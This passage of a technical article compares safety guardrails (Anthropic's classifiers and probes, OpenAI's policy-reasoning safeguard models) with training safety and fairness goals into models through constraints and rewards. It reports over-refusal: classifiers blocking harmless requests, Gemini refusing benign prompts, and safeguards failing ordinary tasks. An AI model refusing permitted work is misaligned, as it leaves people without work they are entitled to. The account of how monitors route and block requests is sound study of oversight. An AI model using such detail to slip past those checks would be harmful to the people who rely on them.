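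By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules, produced new training data from them and retrained the small classifier, without having to retrain Fable itself. In the company's tests, the system then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. The company says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

A separate guardrail also lets testers compare two versions of the safeguards around the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new cybersecurity classifier in June, within three weeks of a government order that led it to suspend the model. Researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong. However, the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.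 If Anthropic had changed the model's parameters instead, testers would also have had to check whether its other abilities had changed.

### Classifiers that take the policy as input

OpenAI's older safety classifiers learned a policy indirectly, from thousands of examples that people had labeled safe or unsafe. The classifiers were not given the policy itself, so changing it meant retraining them.

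OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that judge text against a policy the developer writes. The model returns a verdict and its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating, test it on some examples and reword it the same day. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one way to connect such a model to other software, in which the policy becomes the model's standing instructions and each reply ends with a one-word verdict of violation or safe.

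OpenAI built the gpt-oss-safeguard models on an approach it had developed for Safety Reasoner, an internal tool. It trained that tool by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. When OpenAI launches a new product, it often starts with a strict policy and relaxes it as it learns more about the risks. In one internal test, an answer counted as correct only if the model judged a text correctly under several policies at once. The safeguard models did better on this test than gpt-5-thinking, although OpenAI describes them as much smaller.

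According to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than a model that reasons through a policy. Such reasoning also takes a lot of computation, as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant material and runs Safety Reasoner only on what they find.

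### One model with two sets of safeguards

Guardrails also let a company set different limits for different customers of the same model. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations. The two have identical parameters, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. Fable has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted customers.

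When a Fable user asks for help with a cyberattack, a small classifier called a probe examines the model's internal calculations and flags the request as cybersecurity-related. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, the system sends a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model, so the user still gets a reply. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the original Fable 5.

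The safeguards greatly affect what each customer can do. With them off, Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in part of the Firefox browser. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because the classifiers consistently intervene.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes separate access programmes for security specialists and life scientists. A biologist can therefore get permission for advanced research without getting permission to build exploits. If Anthropic instead trained a separate model for each profession, it would have to test each one and update it whenever a rule changed.

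The safeguards also hinder ordinary users. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests everyday computer work and not attacks, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which the safeguards intervened.

### When almost every request is harmless

Even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

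| | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

Fewer than 2% of blocked requests are harmful. Catching the last harmful request would barely change that share, because the number of wrong blocks depends mainly on the harmless traffic. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.05% would reduce wrong blocks to about 500, and roughly one in six blocked requests would then be harmful.

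The filter wrongly blocks about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. That is probably too many if the harm is a rude joke, but it may be worthwhile if the harm is a biological weapon. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

When a guardrail flags a request by mistake, sending it to a weaker model does less harm than refusing it. Someone with a simple medical question may still get a good answer from the weaker model. A researcher who needs the stronger model for drug development benefits much less.

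Anthropic has also measured how often its classifiers refuse ordinary users' requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers trained on examples that a language model generated from written rules. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Anthropic's chatbot, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more conversations. Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, says the increase was not statistically significant.

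The next version refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. That is about 500 refusals per million harmless requests, compared with 3,800 at a rate of 0.38%. The comparison is rough because Anthropic took the two measurements at different times. No outside group produced either figure.

The more recent improvements are harder to interpret. Anthropic expects its programming tool to interrupt users about 60% less often with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, partly because the new rules allow people to look for weaknesses in source code, which the old rules blocked. The 60% figure doesn't separate the effect of a less restrictive policy from the effect of a classifier that makes fewer mistakes.

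### Reusing the model's own computation

A separate guardrail adds computation because it processes text that the main model has already processed. The 2025 version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. A more accurate design, which examined each answer together with the request that prompted it, increased computation by 50%.

Anthropic reduced the extra computation by checking traffic in two stages. First, a linear probe computes a score from the internal numbers that the language model already produces as it writes, which adds almost no computation. The system then sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. If the probe flags 5% of a million requests, the larger classifier examines only 50,000. If it wrongly blocks 1% of those, only 500 requests are affected.

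Anthropic says this design adds about 1% to computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper on the design, reports that it uses one fortieth of the computation needed to run the more accurate classifier alone.

Krishna and colleagues at Apple tested a related design called an adapter, a small network that runs beside the main model and takes the model's internal numbers as input. They measured accuracy as the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gets 0.5. With one model, a small separate guardrail scored 0.61 at detecting false statements in summaries. The adapter and a separate guardrail as large as the model both scored 0.88, but the large guardrail doubled the computation, while the adapter added less than 1%.

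The benefit varied with the task. For hate speech, the small separate guardrail already scored 0.92, and the adapter raised that to 0.98. With two of the other models tested, the large guardrail remained slightly better at detecting false statements.

An adapter lacks some of the independence that makes guardrails attractive. It takes one model's internal numbers as input, so a developer who replaces the model generally has to train a new adapter. A separate text classifier can stay in place, although its developer should still test it on the new model's answers.

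### Training safety into the model

Supporters of building safety into the model point out that this approach needs no second program at run time and can shape the whole answer. A guardrail that blocks a medical answer leaves the user with nothing, while a well-trained model can explain the general facts and leave out the dangerous part. OpenAI trains its main reasoning models to apply its safety policies themselves and says they are safer in several respects than earlier models, despite being more capable.

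Krishna and colleagues measured how much safety training can weaken a model's other abilities. They started with Zephyr-7B, a small language model without explicit safety training. Safety training on human preferences cut its score on a test of harmful answers from 0.58 to 0.04, with no added computation at run time. But its score for conversation fell from 7.07 to 6.37, and on a broad knowledge test from 51.2 to 46.0. Researchers call this loss of ability the alignment tax.

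The researchers then combined a classifier with an adapter trained for safety. At each step, a language model assigns every possible next word a number, and higher numbers make a word more likely. The combined system uses

$$\lambda z_{\text{model}}+(1-\lambda)z_{\text{adapter}},$$

where $z_{\text{model}}$ and $z_{\text{adapter}}$ are the numbers from the original model and the adapter. If the classifier judges a request safe, $\lambda$ is 1 and the original model answers alone. If it judges the request unsafe, $\lambda$ drops, to 0 at the strongest setting, and the adapter takes over. This system matched the safety-trained model's score of 0.04 for harmful answers while keeping a conversation score of 6.89 and a knowledge score of 48.7.

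The experiment supports applying safety measures selectively, at least in a small model. It doesn't show that the largest models would lose as much from safety training, and Krishna and colleagues say this effect matters most for smaller ones. The combined system also depends on its classifier, because a dangerous request that the classifier misses goes to a model without safety training.

Trained behaviour can also get worse from one version to the next. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt improved the results. This is a reason to keep guardrails even around a model with extensive safety training.

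### Diversity in generated images

Checking an image generator's outputs one at a time can catch a violent or indecent picture of a firefighter, but not a failure to draw women as firefighters. Detecting that requires looking at many outputs together, as does measuring the diversity of a recommendation list.

OpenAI removed graphic and explicit pictures from the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator it introduced in 2022, to make the model safer. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that, without a correction, models trained on the filtered data sometimes generated more images of men and fewer of women than models trained on the original data.

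OpenAI announced another change on July 18, 2022, according to the news site ForkLog. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says the change worked "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

A system can produce such variety without comparing pictures, for instance by adding randomly chosen descriptions to prompts. If it adds "woman" to half the requests for a firefighter and "man" to the rest, the mix will be about even over many pictures. But in a set of four pictures, all the firefighters will still be the same gender one time in eight. OpenAI's result shows that people noticed more variety, but not whether it suited each request.

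In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's generation of images of people after it drew people of several races when users asked for particular historical groups, such as German soldiers in 1943. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests that clearly should not show a range. He added that the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring images of people about six months later, with a new image model.

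"Tuning" could mean changing the model's parameters, its instructions or both, so critics can't simply blame outside rules for this failure. Either way, the rule needs the right exceptions. A request for "a German soldier in 1943" specifies neither race nor gender, so it meets OpenAI's condition for DALL·E 2, even though only some people would be historically accurate.

Developers can instead train the generator to produce a chosen mix. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that generates a batch of pictures for a prompt and uses a classifier to estimate characteristics such as the gender of each person shown. The method then identifies which pictures would have to change for the batch to match the target. If eight of ten firefighters look like men and the target is half, it pushes about three of those eight towards looking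 like women. The pixels change smoothly with the generator's parameters, so the training program can calculate a gradient through the pictures, which it can't do through a chatbot's words.

The method reduced gender and racial imbalances in pictures of people in various occupations. Its target can also be an uneven mix, such as 75% young and 25% old people. So at least one kind of diversity can be built into the training loss, and the finished generator then needs no extra step for each request. But someone still has to choose the target and decide which prompts it covers, and changing either requires more training.

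By October 2025, OpenAI was using Safety Reasoner to evaluate images and videos step by step and block unsafe ones as the system generated them. This approach suits rules about what a single picture may contain. To control the mix of people across thousands of pictures, a company still needs a rule for prompts, as in DALL·E 2, or a generator trained towards a target mix.

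## The case for putting the goal into the loss

Training an image generator towards a chosen mix of people reflects a broader view that a model learns only what lowers its loss, and so never learns to serve a goal that developers leave out of training. Supporters accept that fairness and diversity are harder to train on than accuracy, but they regard missing gradients and biased batches as solvable technical problems.

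Suppose a small lending model can use only one of two measures of an applicant's finances. The first predicts repayment correctly 80% of the time but tends to be higher in one group than in another. The second is right 79% of the time and has the same distribution in both groups. Training for accuracy alone selects the first. A later program that receives only the model's scores can shift them, but it can't replace them with scores based on the second measure. If the loss included fairness, training could select the second measure, lowering accuracy by one percentage point.

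Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* that adjusting a ranked list after training makes it difficult to reach the best ranking quality available at a given level of fairness. Cotter and colleagues make a similar argument about controlling the share of cases a model marks positive. A developer can reach a target share by moving the threshold after training, but a model trained with the target may be more accurate at that share.

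### Smooth counts and penalties

The simplest method replaces each yes-or-no decision with a smooth function and adds a penalty to the loss. Kumar and colleagues use a sigmoid,

$$\sigma_\tau(s-t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau(s-t)}},$$

where $s$ is a person's score, $t$ is the threshold and $\tau$ sets how steep the curve is. With a threshold of 0.5 and $\tau$ at 10, an applicant who scores 0.42 counts as 0.31 of an approval. At 0.43, the same applicant counts as 0.33. The true decision is a refusal both times, but the smoothed one has a gradient. Averaging it over each group gives smoothed approval rates $\tilde r_a$ and $\tilde r_b$, and training can then minimise

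$$\text{loss}(w)+C\,\big(\tilde r_a(w)-\tilde r_b(w)\big)^2.$$

The developer has to find a suitable $C$ by trial. Each additional goal needs its own weight, and Cotter and colleagues warn that the weights can interact in unexpected ways. They prefer constraints because each one has a fixed meaning. A requirement to find 80% of the positive cases in India means the same thing however many other constraints there are.

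A smooth count can also differ greatly from the true one. Another common surrogate, the hinge, counts a person with score $s$ as $\max(0, 1+s)$ when the selection threshold is zero. If ten people all score −0.5, the model selects nobody, but the hinge counts each person as half selected, for an apparent selection rate of 50%. If the developer limits the hinge rate to 20%, training has to push the scores down further even though the model already selects nobody. Narasimhan, Cotter and Gupta (2019), in *Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium*, note that such upper bounds can restrict a model too much or even leave no model that satisfies the limits.

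### Weights that adjust during training

A developer who knows the limit but not the right penalty weight can let the program find the weight. The standard tool is the Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal L(\theta,\lambda)=g_0(\theta)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,g_i(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $g_0$ is the ordinary loss and $g_i$ is the amount by which the model exceeds limit $i$. Each $\lambda_i$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that grows while the model breaks the limit and shrinks when it has room to spare.

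Suppose the limit on a gap is 0.02, the current gap is 0.10 and each update adds five times the difference between the gap and the limit to the multiplier. The multiplier rises from 0 to 0.4, so the next training steps put more weight on closing the gap. If the gap falls to 0.05, the multiplier rises to 0.55. If the gap then drops to 0.01, which is below the limit, the multiplier falls to 0.5. Researchers describe this as a game in which one player changes the model to lower $\mathcal L$ and the other changes the multipliers to raise it.

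Multipliers also help with the batch bias that affects fairness penalties. Because the gap has a separate limit in each direction, each with its own multiplier, training can use the signed gap, which splits into one term per person. When the gap reverses, the multiplier on the opposite limit grows and pushes the gap back.

### Group limits as individual costs

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, use this property to turn a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training problems. While the multipliers stay fixed, each person has one cost for a refusal and another for an approval. A wrong decision costs 1. For demographic parity, approving someone from group $a$ costs an additional

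$$\frac{\lambda_a}{p_a}-\sum_{a'}\lambda_{a'},$$

where $p_a$ is the group's share of the data. Here $\lambda_a$ combines the multipliers for the two directions, so it can be negative.

Suppose groups A and B are equally large and the model approves too many people from A. With $\lambda_A$ at 0.1 and $\lambda_B$ at 0, each approval costs 0.1 more in group A and 0.1 less in group B:

| Applicant | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | Difference |
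|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A, would default | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| B, would repay | 1 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| B, would default | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The difference between the two costs becomes that example's weight. Training now gives more weight to wrong approvals in group A and wrong refusals in group B. Any training program that accepts weighted examples can do this without information about groups or fairness. For equalized odds, the adjustment depends on the person's true outcome as well as their group.

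The full procedure repeats this step. The first round trains a model with no net adjustment. The program then measures each group's approval rate on the whole training set, raises the multipliers on the limits the model breaks and trains another model with the new costs. It stops when neither player could improve its result by more than a chosen tolerance. Halving the tolerance can quadruple the maximum number of rounds. Every round trains a complete model, so this is manageable for a small model but takes a lot of compute for a large one.

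Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets covering income, reoffending, bar exam results and occupations. Almost all the methods they compared, including simpler ones, greatly reduced the gaps with little loss of accuracy. The largest relative increase in error was on Dutch census data. Their method matched or beat the alternatives, within statistical uncertainty.

Developers can use the method through AIF360, a fairness software library. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on such tools, the developer sets a bound and the gap between two groups can be at most twice that bound. The gap can be larger than the bound because the method compares each group with the overall rate. With a bound of 2 percentage points, one group can be 2 points above that rate and another 2 points below it. The gap can exceed this limit on new data.

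The method can't enforce predictive parity, which requires equal precision across groups, because the reduction doesn't allow a denominator that depends on the model's decisions. Narasimhan and colleagues handle some goals of this kind by adding a variable for each rate. The ratio then applies to the added variables, and the model only has to keep its rates consistent with them. They prove convergence for convex functions of the rates, but not for their algorithms that compare ratios between groups.

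### Why the answer may be several models

Agarwal's procedure returns a randomized classifier, which randomly draws one model from a set to make each decision. This can satisfy a limit while losing less accuracy than any single model in the set would.

Suppose one model has an error rate of 10% and favours group A by 8 percentage points, while another has an error rate of 14% and favours group B by 8 points. Using each half the time brings the average gap to zero, with an error rate of 12%. If the largest gap allowed is 2 points, the first model can be used 62.5% of the time, which lowers the error rate to 11.5%.

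Neural networks provide another reason to use a mixture of models. Cotter and colleagues show that the game may have no single model at which both players would stop. Training can then swing between accurate models that break the limits and less accurate ones that satisfy them. They saw such swings on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. In one version, the last model broke its limit by 12.8 percentage points on the training data, compared with 11.5 for a model trained without limits.

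A randomized classifier can give different decisions to two identical applicants, or to one applicant who applies twice. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that this may feel unfair, and that such classifiers take more memory and are harder to test. *FIFA* (2022), a paper on fairness with imbalanced data, points out that storing every intermediate model is less feasible when the models are large.

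Cotter and colleagues reduce the storage problem by proving that with $m$ constraints, a mixture of at most $m+1$ models is enough. They find this mixture with a linear program. In their experiments, the best single model from training often worked about as well as a mixture, although it came with no guarantee.

Agarwal and colleagues offer another way to get a single model, which is to try a grid of multiplier values and keep the model that best balances accuracy and fairness. With two groups, this closely matched the randomized version on test data. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, so trying ten values per dimension requires training 1,000 models for the first and 1,000,000 for the second.

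### Multipliers set by the true rates

The reduction assumes that a program can find the best model for any set of costs. Neural networks learn by following a gradient, and costs that depend on yes-or-no decisions don't provide one. The usual solution is to replace those costs with a surrogate in the Lagrangian, but then training satisfies limits on the surrogate instead of the real limits.

Cotter and colleagues noticed that only one of the two players needs a gradient. Changing the model requires knowing how the rates respond to its parameters. Changing a multiplier only requires knowing what the rates are, which a program can find by counting decisions. They therefore give the players different objectives:

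$$\mathcal L_\theta=\lambda_0\,g_0(\theta)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\tilde g_i(\theta),\qquad \mathcal L_\lambda=\sum_i\lambda_i\,g_i(\theta).$$

The model player lowers $\mathcal L_\theta$, which contains the smooth surrogates $\tilde g_i$. The multiplier player raises $\mathcal L_\lambda$, which contains the true limits $g_i$. The weights, including $\lambda_0$ on the ordinary loss, add up to 1. This is the proxy-Lagrangian, and one round of training works as follows:

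1. The program counts the model's decisions and calculates the true rates.
2. It shifts weight towards the limits that the model breaks. If the model satisfies all of them, the weight moves back to the ordinary loss.
3. It changes the model's parameters by following the gradient of the surrogates with these weights.

Cotter and colleagues prove that a mixture of the resulting models nearly satisfies the true limits on average, with a loss nearly as low as that of the best model satisfying the stricter surrogate limits. The proof assumes a program that finds a nearly optimal model in each round. For neural networks, they use gradient descent, which may not meet that assumption.

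One of their experiments used data from Google, where a model had to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same business. The model had to recognise at least 95% of the matching pairs in each of 16 countries, and also among chains and among other businesses. Its accuracy on other businesses could be at most 10 percentage points lower than on chains. The researchers trained a small neural network on 11,560 pairs and tested it on 3,856. The two constrained versions below are both mixtures of models:

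| Training | Test error | Worst violation in training | Worst violation in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 15.2% | 17.3 points | 23.6 points |
| Surrogate for both players | 25.4% | 0 | 2.8 points |
| True rates set the multipliers | 19.8% | 0 | 9.0 points |

Both constrained models satisfied every limit on the training data, but the one using true rates made far fewer errors than the one using a hinge surrogate. This fits the argument that a hinge surrogate restricts a model more than necessary. On new pairs, however, the true-rate model's largest violation of a limit was 9 points. The surrogate model met the limits better but was much less accurate.

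Cotter and colleagues consider the results of all seven experiments inconclusive on whether the proxy-Lagrangian finds better solutions in practice. They still advise developers to set the multipliers based on the true rates, because using a surrogate for both players generally gave worse test results and is hardly any simpler.

### Smooth ranks

A loss that depends on rankings requires a smooth replacement for sorting. An item's rank is 1 plus the number of items that score higher, so a developer can approximate it by replacing each comparison with a smooth function and adding up the results.

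Consider again two items, where the user wants the one in second place. The other item scores 2.0. With a sigmoid and $\tau$ at 10, the wanted item's smoothed rank and the resulting NDCG change as its score rises:

| Score of wanted item | True NDCG | Smoothed rank | Smoothed NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 0.63 | 1.73 | 0.69 |
| 1.95 | 0.63 | 1.62 | 0.72 |
| 1.99 | 0.63 | 1.52 | 0.75 |
| 2.01 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.76 |

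The smoothed version rises steadily, which gives training a gradient to follow, but it changes only slightly at the point where the order changes, which is what matters to the user. A steeper sigmoid would change more at that point and would be flatter everywhere else.

Estimating a rank from a sample of items introduces bias that smoothing doesn't remove. Zhang and colleagues reduce it by keeping a running estimate of each item's rank. Suppose the running estimate places an item 40% of the way down the list, and the estimate from a new sample is 70%. If the new sample has a weight of 0.3, the running estimate becomes $0.3\times0.7+0.7\times0.4=0.49$. One unusual sample therefore has less influence on the gradient.

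### Fairness in the top positions

Zhang and colleagues use these tools to train for fairness among the first $K$ items, since an employer may interview only the top ten candidates. They measure an item's exposure by its score,

$$e_i=\frac{\exp(h_i)}{\sum_j\exp(h_j)},$$

where $h_i$ is the score of item $i$. For each group, they add up the exposure of the items in the top $K$ and divide by the size of the whole group. The penalty is half the squared difference between the two groups' results.

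Which items belong in the top $K$ depends on a sort, so the method finds a cut-off score instead. It chooses the $\lambda$ that minimises

$$\frac{K+\varepsilon}{N}\lambda+\frac1N\sum_i\max(0,\,h_i-\lambda),$$

where $N$ is the number of items and $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1. Raising $\lambda$ slightly adds to the first term at a rate of $(K+\varepsilon)/N$ and reduces the second at a rate of $1/N$ for each item above the cut-off. Raising it lowers the total as long as more than $K$ items are above the cut-off. The minimum is therefore at the score of item $K+1$, with exactly $K$ items above it. The method smooths this problem slightly, then uses a sigmoid of each item's distance from the cut-off in place of a yes-or-no answer.

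Training provably approaches a point where the gradient of the whole smoothed objective is nearly zero. The number of steps grows with the inverse fourth power of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance can take 16 times as many steps. This result guarantees that training settles down, but it doesn't guarantee that the list is fair or that no better list exists. In practice, the method also leaves out part of the gradient to save computation.

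They tested the method on film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix, with groups such as horror films and all other films. Each test list had 305 films. These are their results with no fairness penalty and with a large one:

| $K$ | NDCG, no penalty | NDCG, penalty | Exposure gap, no penalty | Exposure gap, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.577 | 0.572 | 0.0139 | 0.0095 |
| 100 | 0.591 | 0.585 | 0.0069 | 0.0042 |
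| 200 | 0.597 | 0.590 | 0.0034 | 0.0012 |

For the top 50, the penalty reduced the gap by about a third and NDCG by less than 1%. Training took 127 minutes, the same as a comparable method without a fairness goal. For the top 200, a simpler method that penalises the gap over the whole list did slightly better on both measures, with an NDCG of 0.591 and a gap of 0.0011. The differences in NDCG are much smaller than the reported standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.05. The results support training for top positions when $K$ is small, at least for film genres. The researchers compared their method only with other in-training methods, so the results don't show that it beats re-ranking.

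The exposure measure is itself a surrogate because it uses items' scores instead of their positions. If two items score 2.0 and 1.9, it gives them 52.5% and 47.5% of the exposure. Weighting the positions as NDCG does gives them 61% and 39%. Training could bring the scores closer and make the measured exposure nearly equal without changing the order users see. Zhang and colleagues show that the order of the most unequal lists changed, but their main fairness results use the score-based measure.

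### When the surrogate is fair and the decisions are not

The main objection to training on a surrogate is that a model can satisfy it without meeting the goal. Suppose a model selects everyone who scores above zero and gives two groups these scores:

| Group | Scores | Mean score | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | +3, −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 25% |
| b | −3, +1, +1, +1 | 0 | 75% |

A penalty on the squared difference between the groups' mean scores is zero here, and so is its gradient. The penalty therefore does nothing to correct the model during training, even though the model selects group b three times as often.

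Some early methods for fair training used this surrogate. They constrained the correlation between score and group, which is zero for two groups exactly when their mean scores are equal. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) makes the general point that a classifier can satisfy a relaxed fairness constraint and still be unfair.

For rankings, part of the problem is mathematical. Developers often train on a surrogate, a loss that stands in for the real ranking measure. If the surrogate is convex, training can't get stuck in a local low point that isn't the lowest. If it is calibrated, bringing it close to its minimum also brings the real measure close to its best value. Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari proved in 2012 that some ranking measures have no surrogate with both properties. Developers can still use a non-convex surrogate for those measures, as is common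 in deep learning, but training may end at a poor solution.

A model can also satisfy the real limit in a useless way. In another experiment by Cotter and colleagues, a model predicted which customers would sign up for a bank product, with a limit on differences between age groups. One version trained with a hinge surrogate predicted the more common outcome for every customer, which treated all ages equally but no longer distinguished between customers. Its test error was 11.4%, compared with 9.4% without limits, so a developer looking only at error and fairness might not notice the problem.

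### Closing the gap between surrogate and goal

Supporters of in-training methods reply that a steeper surrogate matches the true count more closely. In the example with equal means, a sigmoid with $\tau$ at 1 gives smoothed selection rates of 44% and 56%, a gap of 12 percentage points. With $\tau$ at 5, the rates are 25.5% and 74.5%, a gap of 49 points, which is close to the true 50. But the curve's slope for people who score −1 or +1 falls from 0.20 to 0.03, which weakens the signal for changing their scores.

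Setting the multipliers by the true rates is a stronger reply, because training then keeps correcting for a 50-point gap even when the surrogate shows no gap. Suppose training can only raise all of group a's scores and lower all of group b's by the same amount. The selections stay the same until that amount passes 1, when the model selects everyone in group a and nobody in group b, so no single amount makes the rates equal. Using the original model two thirds of the time and the new one a third of the time selects 50% of each group. The true rates therefore correct the surrogate's mistake on average, though in this example only by making decisions partly random.

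Kumar and colleagues use the true rates to correct the threshold instead. Suppose a lender wants to keep its false positive rate at 5%. Each time training changes the model, the program estimates how far the threshold must move to hold that rate. If a change raises the smoothed rate by 2 points, and raising the threshold by 0.1 lowers it by 4, the threshold must rise by 0.05. The model's gradient includes the effect of this adjustment. At regular intervals, the program counts actual decisions and resets the threshold to match the target. In tests on image and tabular data, this method often worked significantly better than the leading constrained methods, especially for very low or very high targets.

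Even when training uses true rates, an improvement on the training data may not carry over to new data. Cotter and colleagues trained a model to identify people with high incomes, with limits on how often it could miss them in each of four racial and gender groups. A mixture trained with true rates reduced the worst violation on the training data from 8.0 percentage points to 1.8. On test data, the worst violation was 5.6 points both with and without the limits. The researchers attribute this partly to small samples, since the data included only 345 high-income Black people for training and 179 for testing. With 179 people, a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of almost 4 points.

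Researchers advise developers to set stricter limits in training than they need in use, particularly for small groups. A developer can also set the multipliers using data that the model doesn't train on. The researchers say this improved results on new data in their follow-up work. For demographic parity, a lender can use every application it receives, including those from people who never got a loan and have no repayment record.

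## The case for training on a reward

Developers use smooth surrogates because counting and sorting have no useful gradient. Reward training avoids surrogates by letting the model choose its output at random. If a model shows a good list 50% of the time, a small change in its parameters can raise that to 51%. The list and its score stay the same, but the average score over many choices rises smoothly. The training program samples outputs, scores them and makes the well-scored ones more likely.

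Researchers call the score a reward. It can come from a formula, a program that checks answers, a person or another model. The training program needs only the number, so calculating the reward can involve counting approvals, sorting a list or applying a written policy.

### The policy gradient

Training tries to raise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces output $y$, and $r(y)$ is the reward for that output. The reward for a given output doesn't depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities change:

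$$\nabla J=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y).$$

A program can't add this up over every possible list or answer. But the gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, and substituting $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ for $\nabla\pi$ gives

$$\nabla J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

This is the policy gradient. It is an average over the model's own outputs, so a program can estimate it by sampling some of them, without differentiating the reward.

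Suppose a model shows one of two lists, and only the first earns a reward of 1. It has one parameter $\theta$ and picks the first list with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta=0$, each list has a probability of 0.5:

| Sampled list | Probability | Reward | Slope of log-probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The average estimate is $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0=0.25$. The expected reward here is simply $p$, and its slope is $p(1-p)=0.25$, so the estimate is correct on average.

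Any single estimate is either 0.5 or 0, though, so its error is as large as the gradient itself. Averaging 100 samples reduces the typical error to a tenth of the gradient. If the model picks the good list only 1% of the time, the same relative precision takes 9,900 samples, and 92% of batches of eight contain no reward.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise in the estimate. With a baseline of 0.5, the first list gives $(1-0.5)\times0.5=0.25$ and the second gives $(0-0.5)\times(-0.5)=0.25$, so every sample gives the exact value. A baseline doesn't usually remove all the noise, but subtracting a fixed number never changes the average estimate, because the slopes of the log-probabilities average to zero. When success is rare, the average reward is close to zero, so subtracting it helps little.

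The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It normally also divides the difference by the standard deviation of those rewards.

### From rankings to human preferences

Sorting items by score always produces the same list, so a developer has to add randomness. The Plackett–Luce model does this by filling the list one place at a time. Each remaining item takes the next place with a probability proportional to $\exp(h_i)$, where $h_i$ is its score. Suppose $\exp(h_i)$ is 2 for item A and 1 for items B and C. The order A, B, C then has a probability of $2/4\times1/2=1/4$. That probability changes smoothly with the scores, so training can use a reward for the whole list.

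Random ordering also spreads exposure more evenly. With NDCG's position weights, sorting by score gives two items with scores of 2.0 and 1.9 exposures of 1 and 0.63, respectively. Plackett–Luce sampling gives them about 0.82 and 0.81 on average.

Ashudeep Singh and Thorsten Joachims applied this approach to fairness in their 2019 paper *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*. They reward a model for useful rankings and subtract a penalty when items' exposure is out of proportion to their merit. The model can then learn scores that serve both goals, although each item's score still doesn't depend on the other items in the list.

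Language models already choose at random, because they draw each word from a set of probabilities. What developers lacked was a reward for qualities that only people could judge. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues helped establish a solution in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. A common form is

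$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(a)-R(b))}},$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. If $a$ scores one point more than $b$, the predicted chance that a person prefers $a$ is 73%. This prediction has an ordinary log-loss, so the reward model can learn by following a gradient.

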